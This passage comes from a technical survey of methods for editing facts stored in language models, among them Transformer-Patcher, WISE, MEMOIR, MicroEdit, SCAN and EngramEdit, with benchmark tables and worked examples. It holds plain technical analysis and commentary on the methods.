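Transformer-Patcher stores an edit as an extra neuron in the last MLP layer. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, add one for each token that the model gets wrong. The layer's output, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, gains one more term:

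new output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + a′v′, where a′ = max(0, x·k′ + b′)

Huang, Shen and colleagues train the new key k′, value v′ and threshold term b′, and leave the original weights unchanged. A GRACE entry covers only the activations within a fixed distance of its key, but a neuron responds to every activation on one side of a plane, however far away. The researchers therefore train each new neuron to stay inactive on 40,000 activations saved from other examples.

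The test used BART, a model with 139 million parameters, with about 139 edits per run. The table compares results with and without the training on saved activations.

| Score | With saved activations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase success | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Earlier edits still correct at the end | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Share of original test accuracy kept | 0.996 | 0.154 |

Without the saved activations, the neurons responded to more rewordings but also to a great many other prompts, much as GRACE does with a wide radius. A longer run of 2,308 edits preserved 97% of them and made the model 4.5% larger. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest periodically finetuning the model on the accumulated corrections, then removing the extra neurons.

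### Looking up a weight change

A GRACE value is one fixed vector, which limits how much it can convey. Wang, Li and colleagues give this as a possible reason GRACE did worse when the new answer was a whole sentence. After 600 such edits to Llama 2 7B, the model's perplexity on the edited text was 9.3 with GRACE and 3.1 with their own method.

MELO (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stores small weight changes instead. Each batch of edits gets its own low-rank update, a product of two thin matrices that contains far fewer numbers than a full weight matrix. Activations from similar edits form a cluster with a centre and a radius. If a prompt's activation falls inside a cluster, MELO adds the update linked to the closest stored key. Otherwise it adds nothing.

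This makes the stored content more flexible, but the gate works much like GRACE's. When edits conflict, MELO shrinks the clusters and deletes any earlier edits that end up outside them. Lin and colleagues left MELO out of their evaluation because it shares GRACE's basic framework.

WISE, the method that Wang, Li and colleagues proposed, keeps all its edits in a second copy of one MLP matrix. Write W for the original and W′ for the copy, which is the only part that editing changes. For each prompt, WISE calculates

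s = ‖(W′ − W)a‖

where a is the list of coefficients entering the matrix. This is the length of the vector that switching to W′ would add to the residual stream. If s is larger than the smallest value recorded for any edited prompt, the model uses W′, and otherwise it uses W. Training pushes s above 20 for edited prompts and below 5 for unrelated ones, so the gate doesn't depend on distances that the model happened to learn.

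To reduce interference between edits, WISE divides them into two groups. For each group, it trains a random 20% of the entries in a separate copy of the matrix, then merges the copies. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE scored 0.77 for edit success and 0.72 for paraphrase success, while GRACE scored 0.93 and 0.08. Both had a locality of 1.00. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the training on s, WISE's locality fell to 0.72.

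WISE handles rewordings much better than GRACE, but because its edits share weights, it loses some accuracy on the edits themselves. Many of its errors are partial. For instance, when an edit named Aki Kaurismäki as the architect of Lahti Town Hall, the model answered "Wime Kaurismäki".

Keeping several copies of the matrix instead of merging them helps a little, but the gate must then select the right one. After 3,000 edits, it did so only about 60% of the time. Training each copy to ignore examples from earlier ones raised the gate's accuracy to nearly 88%.

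### Sparse masks over a shared memory

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, also put the edits in an extra matrix, but each edit changes only some of its columns. The matrix, M, starts at zero, so at first it adds nothing to the layer's output. An edit then works as follows:

1. Average the layer's coefficients over all tokens in the prompt and subtract their usual values.
2. Find the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 results.
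3. Apply a fixed shuffle to their positions, so that edits do not always use the model's most active columns. The shuffled positions are the edit's mask.
4. Train only the columns of M that the mask selects, and store the mask.

For a new prompt, MEMOIR computes a mask in the same way and finds the stored mask that shares the most positions with it. If the overlap is above a threshold, the layer adds the output of the columns of M that the stored mask selects, and otherwise it doesn't use M.

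The table shows results on Llama 3 8B with ZsRE. AlphaEdit, which changes the original weights, is there for comparison.

| Method | Edits | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| MEMOIR | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 15,000 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
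| WISE | 15,000 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| MEMOIR | 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Much of this comes from MEMOIR's gate. When Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues used each prompt's own mask without matching it to a stored one, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.68 and paraphrase success from 0.85 to 0.77. Averaging over the whole prompt probably also helps, since rewordings often share the subject's name even when they end differently.

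The locality scores come from an easy test, because a gate can tell ZsRE's unrelated questions apart from an edited prompt without difficulty. They do not measure how often MEMOIR would wrongly apply an edit to a prompt like the one about the Louvre.

### Can a person read the entries?

GRACE's codebook is easy to inspect. Each entry records its intended answer, and an editor can see which prompts fall within its radius. The editor can also delete an entry without changing the model's weights, but this may not restore the previous state exactly. In the example, removing the Louvre entry would leave the tower entry's radius at 0.75. Deleting an entry can also remove more than one edit, since each entry for T5 covered about seven edits on average.

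The stored value is much harder to interpret. GRACE starts it as random numbers and adjusts them until the model gives the right answer. This training doesn't specifically push the numbers toward the model's own direction for Rome, so the result may not match any feature a person could name. Makelov and colleagues showed that a vector can change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

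Individual edits are harder to separate in the other methods. Transformer-Patcher's neurons can be removed one by one, but a MELO update may hold a whole batch of edits, and WISE merges its edits into one matrix. MEMOIR keeps a separate mask for each edit, but every mask covers 29% of the columns. After 15,000 edits, the average column contains changes from about 4,300 of them. Deleting a mask stops prompts from matching that edit, but its changes to those columns remain, mixed with those from other edits.

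## Can edits be stored in sparse features?

MEMOIR gives each edit its own set of columns in an extra matrix, but the columns have no meaning that a person could name. SAEs and transcoders also represent each prompt with a small set of active units, but many of these units have labels. MicroEdit stores facts in the decoder vectors of an SAE, and SCAN stores them in the decoder vectors of transcoders. Both handle reworded prompts much better than GRACE does. It is less clear that this is because the features are interpretable.

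### MicroEdit: retraining the decoder of an SAE

*MicroEdit* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attached a public SAE with about 131,000 features to the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, at layer 30 of 32. At each token, the SAE keeps only the 192 largest coefficients (the TopK rule). Editing changes only the SAE's decoder vectors. The language model and the SAE's encoder stay frozen, so a given prompt always activates the same features.

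As before, the SAE's output is ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ. An edit changes the vectors dⱼ of the active features until the model gives the new answer when ĥ replaces h. The training uses two losses:

R = (1/600n) Σ ‖ĥ − h‖²

E = −log P(new object | prompt, with ĥ in place of h)

R is the reconstruction distance, summed over the n tokens of the edit, and 600 is a scaling constant. Each edit has two stages:

1. Lower R alone, so that the SAE reconstructs the edited prompt unusually well.
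2. Lower R + E, so that the model also gives the new answer.

A mask blocks changes to the decoder vectors of inactive features.

At run time, R also serves as the gate:

output = ĥ if R ≤ τ, otherwise h

For runs of 100 edits or more, the threshold τ was 0.55, the SAE's average distance on 1,000 samples. The gate therefore relies on edited prompts being easier to reconstruct than other prompts. WISE's gate instead opens when its edited matrix would change the output a lot.

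The two losses conflict because an exact copy of h would produce the old answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues found it hard to train on both from the start, so they added the first stage. MicroEdit drops the reconstruction error when the gate opens; otherwise, the model runs as if the SAE were absent.

### How an edit reaches other prompts

A short calculation shows what the sparse features do here. Suppose an edit covers one token and uses plain gradient descent. The gradient for each decoder vector dⱼ is zⱼ times the gradient for ĥ, and zⱼ never changes because the encoder is frozen. However many steps the training takes, every active decoder vector therefore moves in the same direction, u, in proportion to its coefficient:

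Δdⱼ = zⱼu

For another prompt with coefficients yⱼ, the edit changes the SAE's output by (Σⱼ yⱼzⱼ)u. As a share of the change for the edited prompt, this is

s = Σⱼ yⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ zⱼ²

This formula has the same form as the coefficient s in ROME, but uses the prompt's SAE coefficients as the key and omits the matrix C. It is only approximate, because MicroEdit uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step, and because its edits can cover several tokens.

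Suppose the SAE has one feature for the Eiffel Tower, one for questions about location and one for Paris.

| Prompt | Tower | Location | Paris | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| The Louvre is located in | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.36 |
| The French word for cheese is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Most of the edit applies to the reworded prompt, because that prompt shares the tower feature. About a third of the edit also applies to the Louvre prompt, through the two general features. If the SAE had no feature for the tower, the edit would be stored entirely in the general features, and all of it would apply to the Louvre prompt.

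Keeping only 192 features limits which decoder vectors an edit changes and which prompts it affects, but not what the edit can write into the residual stream. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this sparsity confines each edit to the small subspace spanned by the active decoder vectors, but training changes those vectors, so u can point in any direction.

### How well MicroEdit works

The table gives Wang, Wang and colleagues' results for ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B.

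| Edits | Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GRACE | 0.90 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 1 | WISE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 1 | MicroEdit | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | GRACE | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | WISE | 0.61 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | MicroEdit | 0.87 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | GRACE | 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | WISE | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | MicroEdit | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
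| 10,000 | MicroEdit | 0.72 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The unedited model already gives the target answer to 27% of these questions, so GRACE's paraphrase success of 27% or 28% means it did not improve answers to reworded questions. Its 39% after 1,000 edits doesn't fit its other results. MicroEdit does improve answers to reworded questions, though by less as edits accumulate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues report that after 5,000 edits, MicroEdit's average across the three scores is 12 points higher than that of the next-best method, GRACE. The lead is actually about 6 points, because GRACE's three scores average 0.72, not the 0.66 in their table.

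On Mistral 7B, MicroEdit scored 0.80, 0.68 and 0.98 after 1,000 edits. On 600 corrected sentences from biographies, MicroEdit lowered Llama 3's perplexity from 15.8 to 2.3, compared with 3.7 for WISE and 9.9 for GRACE.

MEMOIR, tested on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, did better on ZsRE without an SAE, even after 15,000 edits. This is surprising if sparsity protects earlier edits, because MEMOIR changes 29% of its columns in each edit, while MicroEdit changes about 0.15% of its decoder vectors per token. If each edit covers one token, the average SAE feature is changed in only about 15 of 10,000 edits. This average is probably misleading, because some features are active on a large share of questions and would be changed far more often. MEMOIR subtracts the usual activations before choosing its columns, which makes edits less likely to overlap in this way.

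### SCAN: editing a circuit of transcoder features

MicroEdit uses every active feature at one layer, including ones unrelated to the fact. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to select only the relevant features, using transcoders for the MLP layers throughout the model.

They begin with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributed to the original answer. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors of the transcoders and the score of the old object. Each link from a feature u to a feature v in a later layer gets a weight:

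weight(u → v) = z_u · e_vᵀJd_u

Here z_u is the coefficient of u, d_u is its decoder vector, and e_v is the encoder vector of v. The matrix J maps a small change after u's layer to the resulting change in the input to v's layer. The weight therefore estimates how much v's activity would fall if u were switched off.

A feature can also act through other features. Suppose the tower feature raises the score of "Paris" by 0.2 directly. It also activates a landmark feature with weight 0.5, which affects "Paris" with weight 0.6. The indirect route adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.5. With all the weights in a matrix A, the total influence over routes of every length is

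B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The series ends after a finite number of terms because influence only runs forward through the model.

The rest of the edit goes as follows:

1. For each node, rank the incoming links by total influence and keep the strongest until they account for a set share of the total. Discard the others, along with any nodes that no longer influence anything.
2. From the remaining features, select those active at the subject's last token.
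3. Train the decoder vectors of the selected features for 50 steps to make the new object more probable.
4. Save the new vectors d′_u and the list of selected features.

For a new prompt, SCAN builds another graph, selects features in the same way and compares the two sets. The gate is their Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If it exceeds 0.25, SCAN adds

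Δh = Σ_u z_u(d′_u − d_u)

to the model. Two sets of 200 features would have to share more than 80 to pass. Unlike MicroEdit, SCAN adds only the difference, so the reconstruction error stays in place.

SCAN works much like GRACE with sets of features as keys, because it applies an edit's saved vectors only when a prompt matches that edit. Separate entries need not overwrite one another, which helps explain why earlier edits survive. But the entries are large. SCAN's settings list 450 features for Llama 3.1 8B, and if an edit uses all of them, its vectors contain about 1.8 million numbers, roughly 120 times as many as the GRACE entry described earlier.

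### How well SCAN works

The table shows Liu, Zhong and colleagues' results after 1,000 CounterFact edits, in percent. They required the new object to be the model's top answer, which is stricter than CounterFact's original scoring.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | AlphaEdit | 55.4 | 18.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GRACE | 100 | 0.4 | 99.8 |
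| Gemma 2 2B | MELO | 69.9 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SCAN | 100 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | AlphaEdit | 91.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | GRACE | 100 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | MELO | 88.0 | 32.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | SCAN | 100 | 98.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRACE | 100 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MELO | 90.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SCAN | 100 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

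On ZsRE, SCAN's paraphrase success was 91% to 98%, and its locality was at least 99.9%. On CounterFact's harder locality test, SCAN changed 5% to 8% of the answers it should have left alone. On WikiFactDiff, it changed about 10%.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues also tested the edited models on six general benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). SCAN's scores held steady through 3,000 edits, while those of MEMIT and RECT, another method that changes weights, fell towards zero after 2,000. SCAN's steady scores are good evidence that its gate stays closed on benchmark questions, but weak evidence about the quality of its edits, because SCAN leaves the original weights alone and even bad edits wouldn't lower the scores while the gate is closed.

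### Which features identify a fact?

Many of the features in a pruned graph aren't specific to the fact. Liu, Zhong and colleagues compared "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" with "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of", two prompts about different people that should both continue with "Dutch". Two features, one at layer 19 and one at layer 24, were active in both. To see which words these features promote, the researchers multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix. The top words for the first were "Spanish", "English", "Arabic", "bahasa" and "Hindi", and the second gave a similar list of languages and nationalities. Both features apparently represent languages in general, so editing them could affect the mother tongue the model gives for anyone.

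Neither feature was active within the subject's name, which suggested selecting features by position. The researchers tested several rules on 1,000 CounterFact cases. The table shows how often a similarity threshold of 0.25 correctly matched a rewording to the edited prompt, and how often it correctly rejected a prompt about another subject.

| Features compared | Gemma: rewordings matched | Gemma: others rejected | Qwen: rewordings matched | Qwen: others rejected |
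|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the pruned graph | 41.4 | 40.4 | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| Not active at the prompt's last token | 57.3 | 86.1 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Active at the subject's last token | 93.8 | 92.1 | 99.2 | 93.1 |
| Both conditions | 92.6 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 95.5 |

The full graph did not work as a gate. In both models, the edited prompt shared more of its features with prompts about other subjects than with its own rewordings, probably because the unrelated prompts had the same answer and a similar form. Comparing features only at the subject's last token fixed most of this problem.

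SCAN's final scores are also close to the gate's rates. In Gemma, the gate rejected 92.1% of prompts about other subjects, and locality was 92.0%. In Qwen, the figures were 93.1% and 93.0%. It looks as though the answer changed for nearly every unrelated prompt that passed the gate and stayed the same for nearly every one the gate rejected. For rewordings, the gate matched 93.8% in Gemma and 99.2% in Qwen, and paraphrase success was 89.3% and 98.3%. So the edit almost always works once the gate opens, and most of the errors come from the gate.

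The gate seems to detect the subject's name. In a left-to-right language model, the activation at the last token of a name depends only on the text up to that point, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is made of" activate exactly the same features at "Tower". Only the pruning could distinguish these prompts, because it keeps the features that influenced each prompt's answer. CounterFact's locality prompts don't test whether the gate distinguishes facts about the same subject, because they are about other subjects. One of the paper's examples of a rewording, "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in", is about his birthplace rather than his mother tongue.

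Liu, Zhong and colleagues did not compare SCAN with a gate that only checks whether the prompt contains the subject's name. This comparison would be useful because, in CounterFact, such a gate should match nearly every rewording and reject nearly every prompt about another subject. They also don't explain how SCAN would find the subject in an ordinary user's question, where it isn't already marked as it is in the dataset.

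### What MicroEdit's ablations measure

Wang, Wang and colleagues removed parts of MicroEdit one at a time and made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B with each version.

| Version | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.87 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Without the top-k rule | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Without the first training stage | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Without the gate | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

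When the top-k rule was removed, the gate probably stayed closed, because the score of 0.27 with perfect locality is what the unedited model gets. The result therefore doesn't show that sparsity is essential. The SAE learned to reconstruct activations from 192 features at a time. With thousands of weaker features also switched on, its reconstructions would be poor, and R would be above the threshold for almost every prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of controlling R and to interference between edits. To separate the two, they would have to remove the top-k rule and the gate together, which they did not report doing. The version without the first training stage probably failed in much the same way, as R was often too high for the gate to open.

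The version without the gate is more informative because every prompt went through the edited SAE. Edit and paraphrase success barely changed, so the decoder vectors do hold usable edits. Locality fell to 0.67, but an unedited SAE would also have caused some of that loss because its reconstructions are imperfect.

This version also shows that a stricter or looser gate can't fix MicroEdit's trouble with rewordings. The results for different thresholds agree:

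| Threshold τ | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Raising the threshold beyond 0.55 lets in more unrelated prompts but helps almost no more rewordings succeed. About a third of rewordings fail even when the edited SAE is always on. In GRACE, rewordings usually fail because they fall outside the radius. In MicroEdit, they more often seem to fail because they activate too few of the edited features, or activate them too weakly, to change the answer.

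### Would random features work as well?

Neither paper tests a random or untrained dictionary, so we can't tell whether the edits benefit from features that represent real concepts or whether any sparse code would work as well.

The closest evidence comes from MEMOIR, in which Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which columns an edit may change, using 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B.

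| Columns chosen | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the largest activations | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Positions of the largest activations, after a fixed shuffle | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| A random set fixed for each exact prompt | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| A new random set every time | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Choosing a random set of columns for each exact wording stores the edit well but fails on rewordings, because each rewording gets a different set. Similar prompts therefore need similar sets. But the columns don't need to represent anything relevant. The shuffle improved the scores even though it sends each edit to columns unrelated to the prompt's strongest activations. MEMOIR without its gate also had a locality of 0.68, almost the same as MicroEdit's 0.67.

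For MicroEdit, the natural control is an SAE with a random encoder, because the encoder selects the features and editing retrains the decoder anyway. Korznikov and colleagues trained such SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, freezing the encoder at random values and learning only the decoder and the activation thresholds. On RAVEL, such an SAE scored 0.63, which is most of the roughly 0.72 to 0.74 that fully trained SAEs scored. They did not insert new facts or test transcoders, so the result may not apply to either system.

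SCAN could use the model's own MLP neurons as a control for its transcoder features. The two might give similar results in layers where the features are close to being neurons, but the results of Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that this is not the case in the early layers, where most of SCAN's subject features are.

A control with random features can show a clear difference when the selected features matter. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) found 31 transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B that were active for years in general. They measured how much more probable a relative answer ("most recently") was than one tied to a stated year. For 2020 this difference was −0.052, so the model slightly preferred the dated answer. Reversing the 31 features changed it to 0.036, while reversing 31 random features left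 it at −0.050. The random intervention also made the answers less accurate, but only reversing the selected features changed how the model treated dates. An equivalent test for SCAN would store each edit in random active features and check whether the model did worse on rewordings and unrelated prompts.

### The cost of a graph for every prompt

To check whether an edit applies, GRACE's gate compares one activation with a list of keys, whereas SCAN has to build and prune an attribution graph for every new prompt, including the great majority that are unrelated to any edit. Liu, Zhong and colleagues give no running times.

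Other work gives a rough idea of the computation required. *CodeCircuit* (2026) built graphs for Gemma 2 2B with up to 8,192 feature nodes, the same limit as SCAN. It processed the nodes in batches of 64, so a full graph would take 128 batches, and it skipped prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the computation manageable. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reduced the computation by keeping only the 4,096 most influential features before pruning.

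*ADAG* (2026) reports tracing 10,000 short mathematics prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly 9 seconds of GPU time per prompt, after considerable optimisation. Its graphs used MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, so SCAN could take more or less time. Even a few extra seconds per question would be a long delay for a chatbot, though it might be acceptable for checking a few important answers.

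SCAN would need much less compute if it skipped the graph and compared all the features active at the subject's last token. Some of these features would have little influence on the answer, and the gate might get worse at distinguishing between relations. The published tests don't measure how well the gate distinguishes between relations, so we can't tell from them whether the graph is worth the extra compute.

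### What happens to the labels

Storing facts in features is appealing partly because someone could inspect an edit by reading the labels of the features it changed. But retraining the decoder makes those labels less reliable.

Most labels describe the texts that activate a feature. Activation depends on the encoder, which both MicroEdit and SCAN leave unchanged, so these labels still correctly describe when a feature is active but may no longer describe what it writes into the model. After the edit in the example above, the tower feature would still detect the Eiffel Tower, but its decoder vector would also push the model towards "Rome". The location and Paris features would do the same, since the edit moves every active vector in the same direction. The new fact would be spread across these features, and none of their labels would include it.

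Labelling features by their effect on the model's output would show some of the change. Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, labelled features this way in the SAE that MicroEdit uses, including at the same layer. They set a feature's coefficient to a high value, such as 100, and noted which word the model then repeated. A feature for anger made it repeat "anger". Repeating this test after a series of edits would show whether the feature still had that effect. One edit might change a feature too little to alter the repeated word, but the changes could add up if the feature was involved in hundreds of edits.

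This matters more for MicroEdit than for SCAN. MicroEdit's edits share one decoder, so a feature's output vector gradually becomes a mixture of its original meaning and pieces of many unrelated facts. Undoing one edit requires knowing how much it added to each vector. SCAN saves its modified vectors separately and uses them only when the gate opens, so the original transcoder and its labels still apply to every other prompt.

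## Can a model be built with an editable memory?

GRACE, MicroEdit and SCAN add a memory to a model that was trained without one. Some recent language models instead have a lookup table throughout training, so the rest of the network learns to use what the table returns. In one such model, researchers changed thousands of facts by editing the table, and the model nearly always gave the new answers even when the questions were reworded. But each entry is tied to a phrase rather than a fact, so an edit applies wherever that phrase appears, whatever the question is about.

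### Engram: looking up short phrases

An ordinary transformer takes several layers to work out what a name refers to. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first three layers represent only Wales, the next two represent the title, and the sixth represents Diana herself. The phrase always means the same thing, so a model could look up its meaning instead of computing it each time.

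Engram, a module developed at the AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, does this with n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. At each position, it looks up the last two tokens and the last three:

1. Convert variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", to a single form.
2. Put each n-gram through a hash function, a fixed formula that turns it into a row number in a table. Two phrases can land on the same row by chance, so Engram repeats the lookup with eight formulas, each with its own table.
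3. Join the retrieved vectors into one long vector e, then compute a key k = Ke and a value v = Ve, where K and V are trained matrices.
4. Compare the key with the residual stream h to get a gate g, and add gv to the residual stream.

The gate is

g = σ(h·k / √d)

where d is the number of dimensions of h, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Engram rescales h and k to a standard size first. It also mixes in values from a few earlier positions.

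GRACE uses the activation to select an entry, whereas Engram selects it from the text alone and uses the activation only to set its strength. Software can therefore fetch Engram's entries before the model needs them and keep the table in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU. A table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed two small models by less than 3%.

### Does the table hold the facts?

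Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. In such models, each layer contains many separate MLPs ("experts"), and only a few run for each token. One model had fewer experts and 5.7 billion parameters of Engram tables in their place. It scored 60.4% on MMLU, compared with 57.4% for the other model. It outscored the other model by only 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual recall, but by 5.0 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

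They then switched off the tables in the trained model. On factual tests, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores, and TriviaQA was the worst affected. On reading comprehension, where the prompt supplies a passage containing the answer, it kept 81% to 93%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tables are the model's main store of factual knowledge. They caution that the rest of the model had never run without the tables in training, so switching them off may itself cause disruption.

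Another possible explanation is that the facts are stored in the MLP layers, but later layers rely on the table to recognise the names the facts are about. The gate opened most strongly at the end of fixed phrases, including names such as "Alexander the Great", so without the table the model could fail to recall anything about Alexander. The small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA fit this explanation because they suggest that the model without tables had stored most of the same facts elsewhere. An editor may not need to know where a fact is stored, because Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored.

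Larger models now use similar tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion in its tables and 125 billion elsewhere. According to the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), enlarging the table kept improving the model's predictions of text, but benchmark accuracy levelled off.

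LongCat-Flash-Lite has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in n-gram tables. Its design is simpler: it averages the retrieved vectors with the token's own embedding before the first layer and has no gate.

### EngramEdit: writing facts into the table

To change a fact through such a table, an editor has to deal with the mismatch between facts and phrases. One fact can involve many phrases, because "the Eiffel Tower" and "famous Eiffel Tower" retrieve different three-token entries. One phrase can also appear in prompts about many facts. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, developed a method that handles both problems together:

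1. Ask the model to write four rewordings of the edit prompt, mainly by varying the words just before the subject.
2. Search for a vector δ that makes the model give the new object when added to the table's output at the subject's last token. The same δ has to work for all five wordings. As in ROME, a second term holds the predictions for "Eiffel Tower is a" near their original values.
3. For each wording, list the n-grams of two, three and four tokens that end at the subject's last token. Record them in a matrix A, with a row for each wording and a column for each n-gram. An element is 1 if the wording uses the n-gram and 0 if it does not.
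4. Calculate how much to change each entry so that the changes add up to roughly δ for every wording.

Let U be the matrix of changes, with a row uⱼ for each n-gram, and let B be the matrix of targets, with a row for each wording that contains the δ for its edit. Step 4 finds the U that minimises

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The first term measures how far the wordings are from their targets. The second penalises large changes, and its weight λⱼ is greater for n-grams that are short or common in Wikipedia, because unrelated prompts are more likely to contain them. The solution is

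U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

where Λ is a matrix with the penalties λⱼ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the main experiments, EngramEdit solved this for 100 edits at a time, so an entry shared by several edits received one change that balanced their targets.

EngramEdit leaves the original table unchanged. It stores the edits in a separate table and adds them to the model's own entries at run time. The separate table is indexed by the exact tokens, so two edited phrases don't interfere with each other if their hashes match. The edits sit in an attached table much like GRACE's, but they reach the model through a route that it learned to use in training.

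### An example with one shared entry

Suppose the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and the prompt can be worded as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" or "The famous Eiffel Tower stands in". For simplicity, treat each word as one token, use only n-grams of two and three tokens, and let δ be the single number 1. Both wordings use the entry for "Eiffel Tower", and each also has an entry of its own.

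| Wording | "Eiffel Tower" | "The Eiffel Tower" | "famous Eiffel Tower" | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The famous Eiffel Tower stands in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three middle columns are A and the last column is B. With a penalty of 0.1 on every entry, the formula changes the shared entry by 0.65 and each of the other two by 0.32. Each wording then gets 0.65 + 0.32 = 0.97, close to its target of 1. The shared entry changes most because changing it moves both wordings toward their targets.

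Now suppose "Eiffel Tower" is common in unrelated text, so we raise its penalty to 0.8. The matrix AᵀA + Λ becomes

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

and AᵀB is (2, 1, 1). The solution changes the shared entry by only 0.19 and the others by 0.74, so each wording gets 0.93.

A prompt containing "Paris's Eiffel Tower" would retrieve only the shared entry, and so would get 0.65 of the change under equal penalties but only 0.19 under the heavier penalty. The smaller change is better if the prompt has nothing to do with the tower's location, but the edit may fail if the prompt is another way of asking where the tower is. Generating more rewordings helps because it covers more of the words that might come before the subject.

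In the real experiments, the extra penalty on common phrases made little difference. Without it, locality fell from 85.2% to 84.7% and paraphrase success from 97.0% to 96.5%.

### How well EngramEdit works

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite. The table gives the results in percent. MoEEdit is a ROME-style weight-editing method for mixture-of-experts models.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
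|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Finetuning experts in one layer | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

EngramEdit's locality is only 1.6 points below the unedited model's. EngramEdit's scores aren't directly comparable with SCAN's, because they use CounterFact's more lenient scoring. But on the same test, MoEEdit did much worse than EngramEdit on rewordings.

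Half of EngramEdit's remaining failures on rewordings came from the roughly 2% of test rewordings that contained none of the n-grams it had changed for that fact.

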